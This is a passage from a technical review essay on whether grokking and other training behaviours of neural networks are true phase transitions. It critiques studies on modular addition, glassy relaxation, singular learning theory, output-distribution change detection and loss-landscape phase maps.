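A growing peak in susceptibility may not mean a sharper boundary. The reported susceptibility is the variance across seeds times 50, the number of seeds, whereas the physical definition multiplies the variance by the system's size. Any growth in the reported values must therefore come from the variance. The contrast has no natural upper limit, and its high values may rise with p. If half the runs have a contrast of 2 and the other half move from 6 to 10, the variance rises from 4 to 16, even if the boundary is just as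 wide as before. Dividing each contrast curve by the distance between its low and high ends before computing the variance would remove this effect.

The cumulant has a related problem, because it depends on where zero is. Zero in a magnet means that the spins cancel, but zero head–tail contrast means that the top five directions hold half the variance, which has no special significance. Bi and colleagues describe the contrast as always positive, but the formula gives a negative value whenever the top five hold less than half. If half the runs have a contrast of 0 and the other half have a contrast of 2, the cumulant is 0.33. Adding 2 to every contrast raises the cumulant to 0.55, although the gap between the two groups hasn't changed.

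This zero depends on the choice of five directions as the cut-off. A network that used five equally strong frequencies, with a sine and a cosine for each, would spread its variance over ten directions. Its contrast would be −0.85 with a cut-off at three, 0 at five, and very large at ten, because almost nothing would be left in the denominator. In the data, cut-offs at three and five gave consistent results, but a cut-off at ten weakened the separation at large primes.

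The negative minima are fragile too, because a single run can produce one. A bell curve can't give a negative cumulant, wherever it is centred, so some runs must lie far from the rest. But if 49 seeds have a contrast of 1 and one has a contrast of 5, the cumulant is already −1.05. One of the team's two tests for bimodality checks for a gap with balanced groups on either side, so such an outlier wouldn't trigger it. The same test could also miss real coexistence, since the cumulant is lowest when one phase is rare, so the groups are unbalanced.

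All 50 seeds at a setting used the same split of the table into training and held-out pairs. This isolates the effect of the initial weights and the optimiser, but an unusually easy or hard split would shift the results for all 50 seeds. Testing several splits at each setting would show how much the results depend on the split.

The raw curves are the most convincing evidence that the boundary sharpens between p = 53 and p = 397 in a transformer of width 128, because their steepening doesn't depend on a fitted model or on the zero point of the contrast. However, these sizes span less than a factor of ten, and a boundary that eventually stops narrowing at some small width could look the same over that range.

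### If the network has to grow as well

A theory of the transition can specify which quantity should grow. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derived such a theory for modular addition in a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs. They studied networks trained with random noise until their weights reach equilibrium. The control parameter in their main calculation is the noise strength, σ².

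The order parameter is the strength of a Fourier wave in the weights of a single neuron. When the noise is strong, its most probable value is zero. As the noise weakens, a second solution with a non-zero wave becomes more probable. In an example with p = 401, this second solution becomes non-negligible at σ² of about 0.227, and the zero solution becomes negligible below about 0.175.

Between these two values, only some of a network's neurons have learned the wave. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets in a vapour. When vapour is compressed, some of it condenses, which relieves the pressure on the rest. Similarly, neurons that learn the wave reduce the network's error, which weakens the pressure on the other neurons to learn it. Each neuron jumps from one solution to the other, but the network's error falls gradually, by about 30% over this range.

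Bi and colleagues looked for two peaks across seeds, but the theory predicts two peaks across the neurons of each network. Every seed could have a similar mixture of neurons, so a single peak across seeds is not evidence against the theory. A histogram of wave strengths across the neurons of one near-critical network would be a fairer test.

The two studies also take different limits. In the theory, the network's width has to grow as p⁴, so a width of 128 at p = 53 would have to become about 400,000 at p = 397. Bi and colleagues kept it at 128. A first-order transition in one limit therefore would not contradict a continuous transition or a crossover in the other.

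Rubin and colleagues tested their approach on a second task, in which a network learns a cubic function. They trained 200 networks at each of several scales, increasing width, input dimension and the amount of data together. As scale increased, a sharp transition developed near σ² = 0.18, where the networks began to learn the cubic part. This finite-size scaling towards a limit that the theory specifies is good evidence for the transition in that task.

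Its relevance to grokking is less certain. The modular addition theory uses all p² pairs for training, so it has no held-out pairs on which a network could fail. The team says its approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, though they found the same feature learning in networks trained on finite data. They added an extra penalty on the weights to make the calculation tractable. The theory is therefore better at explaining how neurons can switch abruptly to Fourier waves than why a network memorises first.

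### Glass, traps and avalanches

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reject the first-order account in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* Glass forms when a liquid cools so quickly that its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement, which then relaxes very slowly. They argue that a network similarly memorises because its training loss falls too quickly, and later drifts towards more typical solutions, which generalise.

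Their evidence is a map of entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that have a given training loss and test accuracy. They estimated it for a one-layer transformer with half the modular addition table (p = 67) as training data. At a first-order transition they would expect a barrier, where intermediate settings take up less volume than those at either end, but they found none between memorising and generalising. They also built an optimiser from the same sampling method, and it learned modular addition with almost no delay.

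The map covers only one size, p = 67, and a barrier that becomes prominent in larger systems might not be visible there. The droplet picture also suggests that a barrier could be missed if neurons can learn the wave one at a time, because each neuron may have to cross its own barrier while the whole network's test accuracy rises without one. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adds that the entropy shows which solutions are accessible but doesn't directly describe how training moves between them.

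Bi and colleagues argue that a transition explains the shared crossings and growing susceptibility better than a general slowdown does. But because runs are limited to 40,000 steps, a slowdown that gets worse near a particular training fraction could also produce a boundary there. Longer runs at a few near-critical settings would help distinguish the two explanations.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) is also about barriers, but in the loss instead of the entropy. A linear network with 170 parameters, trained from random weights on a task with two features, learned both in about 10 epochs. When the same network started in a state that contained only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before training noise pushed it out. The logarithm of the escape time increased linearly with batch size divided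 by learning rate, as expected when noise drives a system over a barrier.

This shows that a trap can cause a long delay followed by sudden improvement. But the researchers put the network into the trap on purpose, and a linear network can't memorise its training examples in this task. It is still an open question whether a transformer that has memorised modular addition is in a similar trap. The researchers' prediction about batch size and learning rate would be easy to test on such a transformer.

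The same work provides an argument against treating depth as system size. In a linear network with L layers of weights, the loss from one feature is

½(λ − η)² + (β/2)λ^(2/L),

where η is the strength of the feature in the data, λ is its strength in the network and β is the strength of the weight penalty. With two layers, the best λ is η − β/2, which falls smoothly to zero as β increases. With three layers, the best λ is still η/2 when the solution at zero becomes better, so it drops suddenly. One extra layer turns a continuous transition into a first-order one. The main text of Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, describes the same pattern, although its abstract has the two cases the wrong way round.

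*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) enlarges the model and keeps the task the same. The networks have 81 to 2,001 parameters and learn XOR, a logical function with four possible inputs. At each training step, Wang links the parameters in a random graph and sets a threshold that selects the 10% with the largest gradients. These parameters pass part of their gradient to their neighbours, which may then exceed the threshold too. Each cascade is an avalanche, and its size is the number of updates it contains. The largest avalanche grows with the number of parameters N as N^D.

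The exponent D was 0.90 before the networks learned XOR and 1.20 afterwards. From the smallest network to the largest, the largest avalanche would grow 18-fold if D were 0.90 and 47-fold if it were 1.20. Random gradients gave 0.99, which is unsurprising because a fixed percentage of the parameters always starts above the threshold. The increase in D suggests that learning changes how gradients are correlated.

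Wang's XOR experiment doesn't establish a sharp transition in grokking. All four XOR inputs are in the training set, so a network can't memorise them and fail on new ones. Wang presents this as a way to isolate the change in the gradients, and refers to a companion study with a proper test set. Wang describes D as rising continuously during training. Comparing its values before and after the change doesn't test whether the change gets narrower in larger networks.

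### Critical exponents from merged neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, make the most ambitious comparison with physics. They trained 30 two-layer networks of width 500 on addition modulo 97. In their analogy, the training epoch corresponds to temperature, weight decay to a magnetic field, and the sum of squared weights to magnetisation. The transition they study therefore happens during training rather than across the final networks of a sweep.

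They estimated five critical exponents, which describe how quantities such as susceptibility change near a critical point, in two ways. First, they directly fitted measurements on either side of epoch 145, where test accuracy rose fastest. Second, they used a form of renormalisation, in which physicists merge neighbouring spins into blocks and calculate how the forces between them change. Hidden neurons have no neighbours, so they arranged the neurons in a line with strongly coupled ones close together, merged them in pairs, and derived the exponents from the change in their couplings. The two sets of exponents agreed to within 10%.

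This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The nearest neurons on the line were only about twice as strongly coupled as the most distant ones, so merging neighbours is less justified than in a magnet. The variance of the order parameter peaked at epoch 118, not at 145. Three of the direct fits each cover only about a threefold range of distances from the centre, which is too narrow to establish a power law.

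The merging step also produced two nearly equal growth factors, 1.57 and 1.62. Chen and colleagues assigned the first to weight decay and the second to temperature after seeing which direction weight decay aligned with. If they had swapped the two, the formulas would still have predicted all five direct exponents to within 20%, so the test is unlikely to detect a wrong assignment.

They tested finite-size scaling with seven moduli and a fixed width of 500. The relative spread in the epoch at which runs reached 50% test accuracy shrank as p^(−0.71), so doubling p reduced it by about 39%. A smaller spread means runs grok at more predictable times, which could happen even if the change within each run stayed just as gradual. The average accuracy curves also collapsed onto one another with a similar exponent. But unlike Gibson and colleagues, they didn't align the individual runs before averaging,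 so the collapse doesn't separate more predictable timing from a sharper change within each run.

The accounts differ in what they enlarge as well as in what they conclude.

| Study | What grows | What stays fixed | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Modulus, from 53 to 397 | Width of 128 | Transition of unknown order |
| Rubin and colleagues | Modulus and width, to infinity | Ratio of width to p⁴ | First-order transition |
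| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Modulus of 67 | Glass-like relaxation |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | Nothing | 170 parameters | Escape from a trap |
| Wang | Parameters, from 81 to 2,001 | XOR task | Change in gradient correlations |
| Chen and colleagues | Modulus, seven values | Width of 500 | Critical point during training |

Some of these explanations could be true together. For example, a first-order transition creates states that can trap a system, and slow relaxation can occur with or without a transition. A direct comparison would need the same networks, order parameter and path to infinite size.

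### Models with an exact limit

In a few simpler models, researchers can calculate the infinite limit directly. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, a single attention layer that can combine the words of a sequence by position or by meaning. The control parameter is the number of training examples relative to the dimension of the inputs.

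With few examples, the layer learns the positional mechanism. Above a threshold number of examples, it learns the semantic one, and its error on new data drops noticeably. The threshold is higher when the semantic part of the target is harder to detect. This is close to an ideal phase diagram, because the two phases are mechanisms by construction and the transition doesn't depend on extrapolating from finite networks. But like the switch from a pentagon to two pairs in the toy model of superposition, the transition is a change in which solution has the lower training loss, and actual training could still end in the other solution.

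The second model performs in-context linear regression, the task that Raventós and colleagues used to study task diversity. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) builds on an analysis by Lu and colleagues, who found a transition in task diversity in a simplified linear attention layer. The input dimension d, the number of examples in a prompt ℓ, the number of training prompts n and the number of training tasks k go to infinity together, while the ratios ℓ/d, n/d² and k/d stay fixed.

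A simple version of the formulas shows where a transition can come from. Suppose that tasks are equally likely to point in any direction. If the number of training tasks k is smaller than the number of dimensions d, the tasks leave a share 1 − k/d of the directions uncovered. This share has a kink at k = d, where it reaches zero and stays there as k grows.

This kink is sharp only if the prompts are very long. A short prompt leaves uncertainty about the task, which acts like noise and hides directions that the training tasks cover weakly. The formulas of Letey and colleagues include this through an effective noise level z, which is about 1/(ℓ/d) when there are more than d² training prompts. The effective uncovered share y then satisfies

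y² + y(k/d − 1 + zk/d) − zk/d = 0.

It has the following values with the small output noise used in their simulations. The input dimension is infinite in every row.

| Examples per dimension, ℓ/d | k/d = 0.5 | k/d = 1 | k/d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With two examples per dimension, the change is a gradual crossover even when the system is infinitely large. It becomes a transition only when the prompts also become infinitely long relative to the dimension. A researcher who increased d while keeping ℓ/d at 2 would therefore correctly find a crossover. Increasing ℓ/d as well would make the boundary keep getting sharper.

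The infinite limit can still describe networks of modest size. In simulations with d = 120, Letey and colleagues found errors that closely matched their formula. They also found that more training tasks could increase the error when the test tasks pointed in directions weakly represented in training. Test error alone therefore wouldn't be a reliable order parameter for task diversity.

The boundary's position doesn't carry over to other architectures. Raventós and colleagues used eight-dimensional tasks, so k = d would put the boundary at eight tasks. The threshold they found in transformers with standard nonlinear attention was more than 2,000 times higher.

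## Can boundaries be found without choosing a measure in advance?

A researcher who expects Clocks and Pizzas will design a score that separates the two, and may overlook a third algorithm. Some methods seem to avoid this problem because they don't start from a proposed mechanism. One looks for any sudden change in networks' outputs. Another, from a branch of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory, compares regions of weight space by their fit to the data and their volume. A third sorts networks by the shape of the loss around and between them.

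Each of these methods still requires the researcher to choose something in place of a single measure. Comparing outputs leaves the least to choose, but the researcher must still decide which outputs to compare. Singular learning theory needs a list of regions, and the loss-based method needs a list of measures and some way to tell high values from low ones.

### Looking for any change in the outputs

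*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that physicists use when they don't know the order parameter. The researcher picks evenly spaced values of a control parameter and samples many outputs at each. For every midpoint between adjacent values, the researcher pools the outputs from the L values on each side and calculates how much the two pools differ. A peak in this difference marks a possible boundary.

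The team mostly used a measure that can be written as

D = ½ Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of output x on the left and on the right. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. If a model answers "true" 10% of the time on the left and 90% of the time on the right, and "false" otherwise, D is 0.64.

In one test, Arnold and colleagues asked language models whether a number in the prompt, which served as the control parameter, was larger than 42. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, D peaked clearly at 42 and was fairly flat elsewhere. D had no peak for the base models, which lacked this tuning.

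The method also found a boundary that was harder to predict. When the prompt was just a number, D had a peak between 2020 and 2021 in every Pythia model the team tested. The likely cause is the Pythia tokeniser, which splits text into units before the model reads it. The tokeniser encodes numbers just below 2021 as one unit and numbers from 2021 upwards as two. Few people would have designed an order parameter for this, so the method did find something new. But D only located the boundary, and the team had to examine the tokeniser to explain it.

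### Spacing, pooling and prompts

The height of a peak depends on the grid spacing. If the output distribution changes smoothly, D between neighbouring settings shrinks roughly with the square of the spacing, so halving the spacing cuts it to about a quarter, whereas at a true jump D stays the same. Repeating the analysis on a finer grid therefore helps distinguish the two, although a steep smooth change will look like a jump until the spacing is smaller than its width.

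D can also put boundaries in odd places. Suppose the share of "true" answers is 0% at first, then rises by 10 percentage points per setting until it reaches 100%, and stays there. With L = 1, D is 0.053 at the first and last steps of the rise but 0.010 in the middle. The method would mark a boundary at each end of this steady rise, because a change from 0% to 10% is easier to detect than a change from 40% to 50%.

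The choice of L matters too. Arnold and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of a Pythia model, using seven very short prompts. With L = 1, the average D peaked near checkpoints 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, a single checkpoint behaved differently and the next returned almost to normal, so none of the peaks separated two lasting phases.

A larger L reduces the effect of such outliers. If one checkpoint answers "true" 10% of the time and all the others 90%, D next to the odd checkpoint falls from 0.64 with L = 1 to 0.03 with L = 6. A larger L would also hide a real phase that covered only one or two settings.

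Different prompts also had peaks at different points in training. The choice of outputs would matter for modular addition too. On training pairs, D would be zero between a lookup table and a network that computes the rule. Even on held-out pairs, it would be zero between a Clock and a Pizza that are always right. Comparing full probabilities instead of answers might reveal a difference, but that difference could come merely from one network being more confident.

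A training-condition sweep trains a separate network at each setting, whereas the prompt experiments used the same network on both sides of a midpoint. Two networks can differ just because their seeds differ, so the researcher would need to measure D between networks trained with different seeds at the same setting and look for peaks above that level.

Even a clear peak need not mark a transition. Arnold and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and found peaks near 0.02 and 0.5 for the smallest Pythia model. They think the second is better described as a crossover, partly because they saw a similar peak in a basic model that picks words by overall frequency, regardless of context.

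### Fit and room in weight space

Ordinary training produces one network, while Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. This distribution, called the posterior, depends on how well each setting fits n training examples and on the prior, which is the setting's probability before any data. In singular learning theory, a phase is a region of weight space, and the posterior can shift from one region to another as n grows.

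A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy. For large n, and leaving out smaller terms,

F = nL + λ log n.

Here L is the lowest loss in the region (not the number of pooled settings, as earlier), log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient. λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss close to its lowest value. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small move raises the loss. A region with a low λ contains many slightly different networks with close to the lowest loss.

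Suppose region A has a loss of 0.11 and a learning coefficient of 2, while region B has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 6. B fits better but has less room. The two free energies are equal when

n / log n = (6 − 2) / (0.11 − 0.10) = 400,

which gives n ≈ 3,230.

| Training examples, n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | B's share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 123.8 | 141.4 | Almost 0 |
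| 2,980 | 343.8 | 346.0 | 10% |
| 3,230 | 371.5 | 371.5 | 50% |
| 3,480 | 399.1 | 396.9 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 567.0 | 551.1 | Almost 100% |

The preference moves from 10% to 90% over about 500 examples. If both gaps were ten times larger, as they might be in a larger network, the preference would switch between the regions at the same n, but over only about 50 examples.

### From a pentagon to a hexagon

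*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on networks that compress six features into two dimensions, with exactly one feature active in each input. One possible solution is a pentagon, which ignores the sixth feature, and another is a hexagon, which represents all six.

The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a learning coefficient of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a coefficient of 8.5. The hexagon's coefficient is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers (the sixth feature's bias and the two coordinates of its vector), and each adds 0.5.

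Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which favours small weights and so counts against the hexagon. With this constant, the formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at n = 601. They sampled from the actual posterior at a range of values of n, with ten data sets for each, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is a strong result because the theory gave the losses and coefficients of both shapes without fitting to the experiment. The formula is less reliable for small n, and the team advises against giving much weight to the match below about 400 examples.

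The prior noticeably affects the boundary. The same equation would put the switch at about 445 examples without the constant, and at about 485 with a prior twice as wide.

The bigger choice is the list of regions. To assign a sampled network to a phase, Chen and colleagues counted the corners of the polygon around its feature vectors and the number of positive biases. A corner count is an order parameter like any other. It works well here because the team had already proved that these polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction, and checked that the samples cluster around them. Nobody has a comparable list for a transformer, and the free-energy formula can't be used to produce one because it only compares regions that someone has already defined.

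Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient around a single trained network without such a list, and Chen and colleagues did this throughout training. However, the coefficient can't identify an arrangement by itself. A variant of the pentagon in which the network always outputs the sixth feature's average value instead of zero has a coefficient of 8.5, the same as the hexagon's.

### Why training can disagree with the posterior

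Changes in the posterior as n grows differ from changes during a training run, where n is fixed. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches. The loss often stayed flat while a network was near one polygon, then dropped suddenly as it moved to another.

At n = 1,000, Chen and colleagues' formula favours the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1. Yet they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon during training. Some networks started near a square, became pentagons and stayed there. The posterior covers every region of weight space, but training moves in small steps from a starting point, so it may be unable to reach a distant region or cross a barrier of high loss. They note that the switch may still be possible, but very unlikely at any given step.

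Training can also move a network to a solution with lower posterior probability. Some runs with n = 1,000 examples switched from the ordinary pentagon to the variant that outputs the average. According to the formula, the ordinary pentagon has the higher posterior probability of the two until n reaches about 1,600.

A training transition might have no counterpart in the posterior. If the new region has a lower loss, a lower learning coefficient and a smaller constant than the old one, it has more posterior mass at every n, so no posterior transition occurs between them. Chen and colleagues propose that in practice every transition during training has a matching one in the posterior at some n. The transitions they observed fit this hypothesis, except for two for which their analysis was inconclusive.

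In a sweep over the amount of data, a map based on the posterior would show hexagons at n = 1,000, while a map of trained networks could show squares and pentagons there.

### Curvature, connectivity and similarity

Researchers can also compare trained networks by their loss landscapes, where the loss is a function of all the weights. For *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of networks. In their main sweep, they varied the width of ResNet18, an image classifier, and the batch size used to train it. Smaller batches make the updates noisier. They averaged each measurement over five runs per setting.

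They measured how sharply the loss curves upwards around each network. They also measured the connectivity between two networks trained from different seeds. To do this, they searched for a curve through weight space that joins the two networks with as little loss as possible, found the point on the curve whose loss differs most from the average of the two ends, and subtracted its loss from that average. If both networks make 2% errors and the worst point on the curve makes 12%, the connectivity is −10, which indicates a barrier. A value near zero means the networks are well connected. A positive value means the curve passes through better networks than the two at its ends, so training failed to find a good solution. They also measured how similar the two networks' outputs were.

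These measurements gave the following phases.

| Phase | Training loss | Curvature | Connectivity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | Negative | Not used |
| II | High | High | Positive | Not used |
| III | Low | Low | Negative | Not used |
| IV-A | Low | Low | Near zero | Lower |
| IV-B | Low | Low | Near zero | Higher |

Yang and colleagues located the boundaries by eye on heat maps and defined the phases with words such as "large" and "small". This matters little at the boundary between high and low training loss, where the loss falls more than tenfold. It matters more between IV-A and IV-B, because they describe the change there as a smooth crossover, and another reader could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

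The measures are choices too, and curvature is a questionable one because, like weight norm, it can change when the network's function doesn't. For example, if a network's output depends only on the product of its two weights, ab, and its loss is (ab − 1)², then the total curvature is 4 when a = b = 1 and 8.5 when a = 2 and b = 1/2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is one reason they added measures that compare networks. But they measured similarity on outputs, so two networks that reach the same answers through different circuits would count as similar.

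Choosing a different measure gives a different map. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, followed the singular values of the weight matrices, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They found three phases, in which networks learn well, get stuck, or can't learn because of noise. One of their axes was the size of the initial weights rather than the width, so the two maps don't conflict, but neither shows how many phases there really are.

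### What the landscape phases predict

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy was highest in phase IV-B, where loss and curvature are low and the networks are well connected and similar to one another. Curvature alone could not account for the differences in test accuracy, since it was almost the same in phases III and IV-A even though accuracy was lower in phase III. The loss, curvature, connectivity and similarity measures use only training data, so they provide some independent information about how well a network generalises.

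Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) repeated the mapping on a wider variety of networks in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*. They trained about 2,500 networks in 12 collections, including image classifiers, GPT-2 language models and networks that solve a physics equation. They report that the phases appeared in every collection.

That finding is limited because the team chose the ranges of the training settings so that the known phases would appear. They explored the extremes first, confirmed that there were transitions, and then filled in the grid. This suited their aim of building a varied collection of networks. The finding shows that settings exist that produce each phase in many kinds of network, but not that a researcher who chose the ranges for other reasons would find the same phases.

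Anyone comparing the two papers should also check the labels. Schürholt and colleagues define IV-A as the region with more similar networks, which reverses Yang and colleagues' labels, but they later describe IV-B as the region with the best test accuracy.

The more valuable results are about how the networks can be used afterwards. Networks from phase IV generally adapted better to a new image task and often kept more of their accuracy when the team removed a large share of their weights. Combining the predictions of several networks helped most where the networks were well connected. Merging the weights of networks from different seeds worked poorly where there was a barrier between them. That result is less surprising, because connectivity comes close to measuring it directly. A phase label can therefore help someone decide how to use a network, even though it doesn't identify its mechanism.

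The predictions don't always carry over. When the team moved networks from one image data set to a less closely related one, a different region performed best. In the physics networks, the best performers had high rather than low curvature. Schürholt and colleagues suggest that low learning rates may trap these networks in flat but poor solutions, while the best solutions are sharp.
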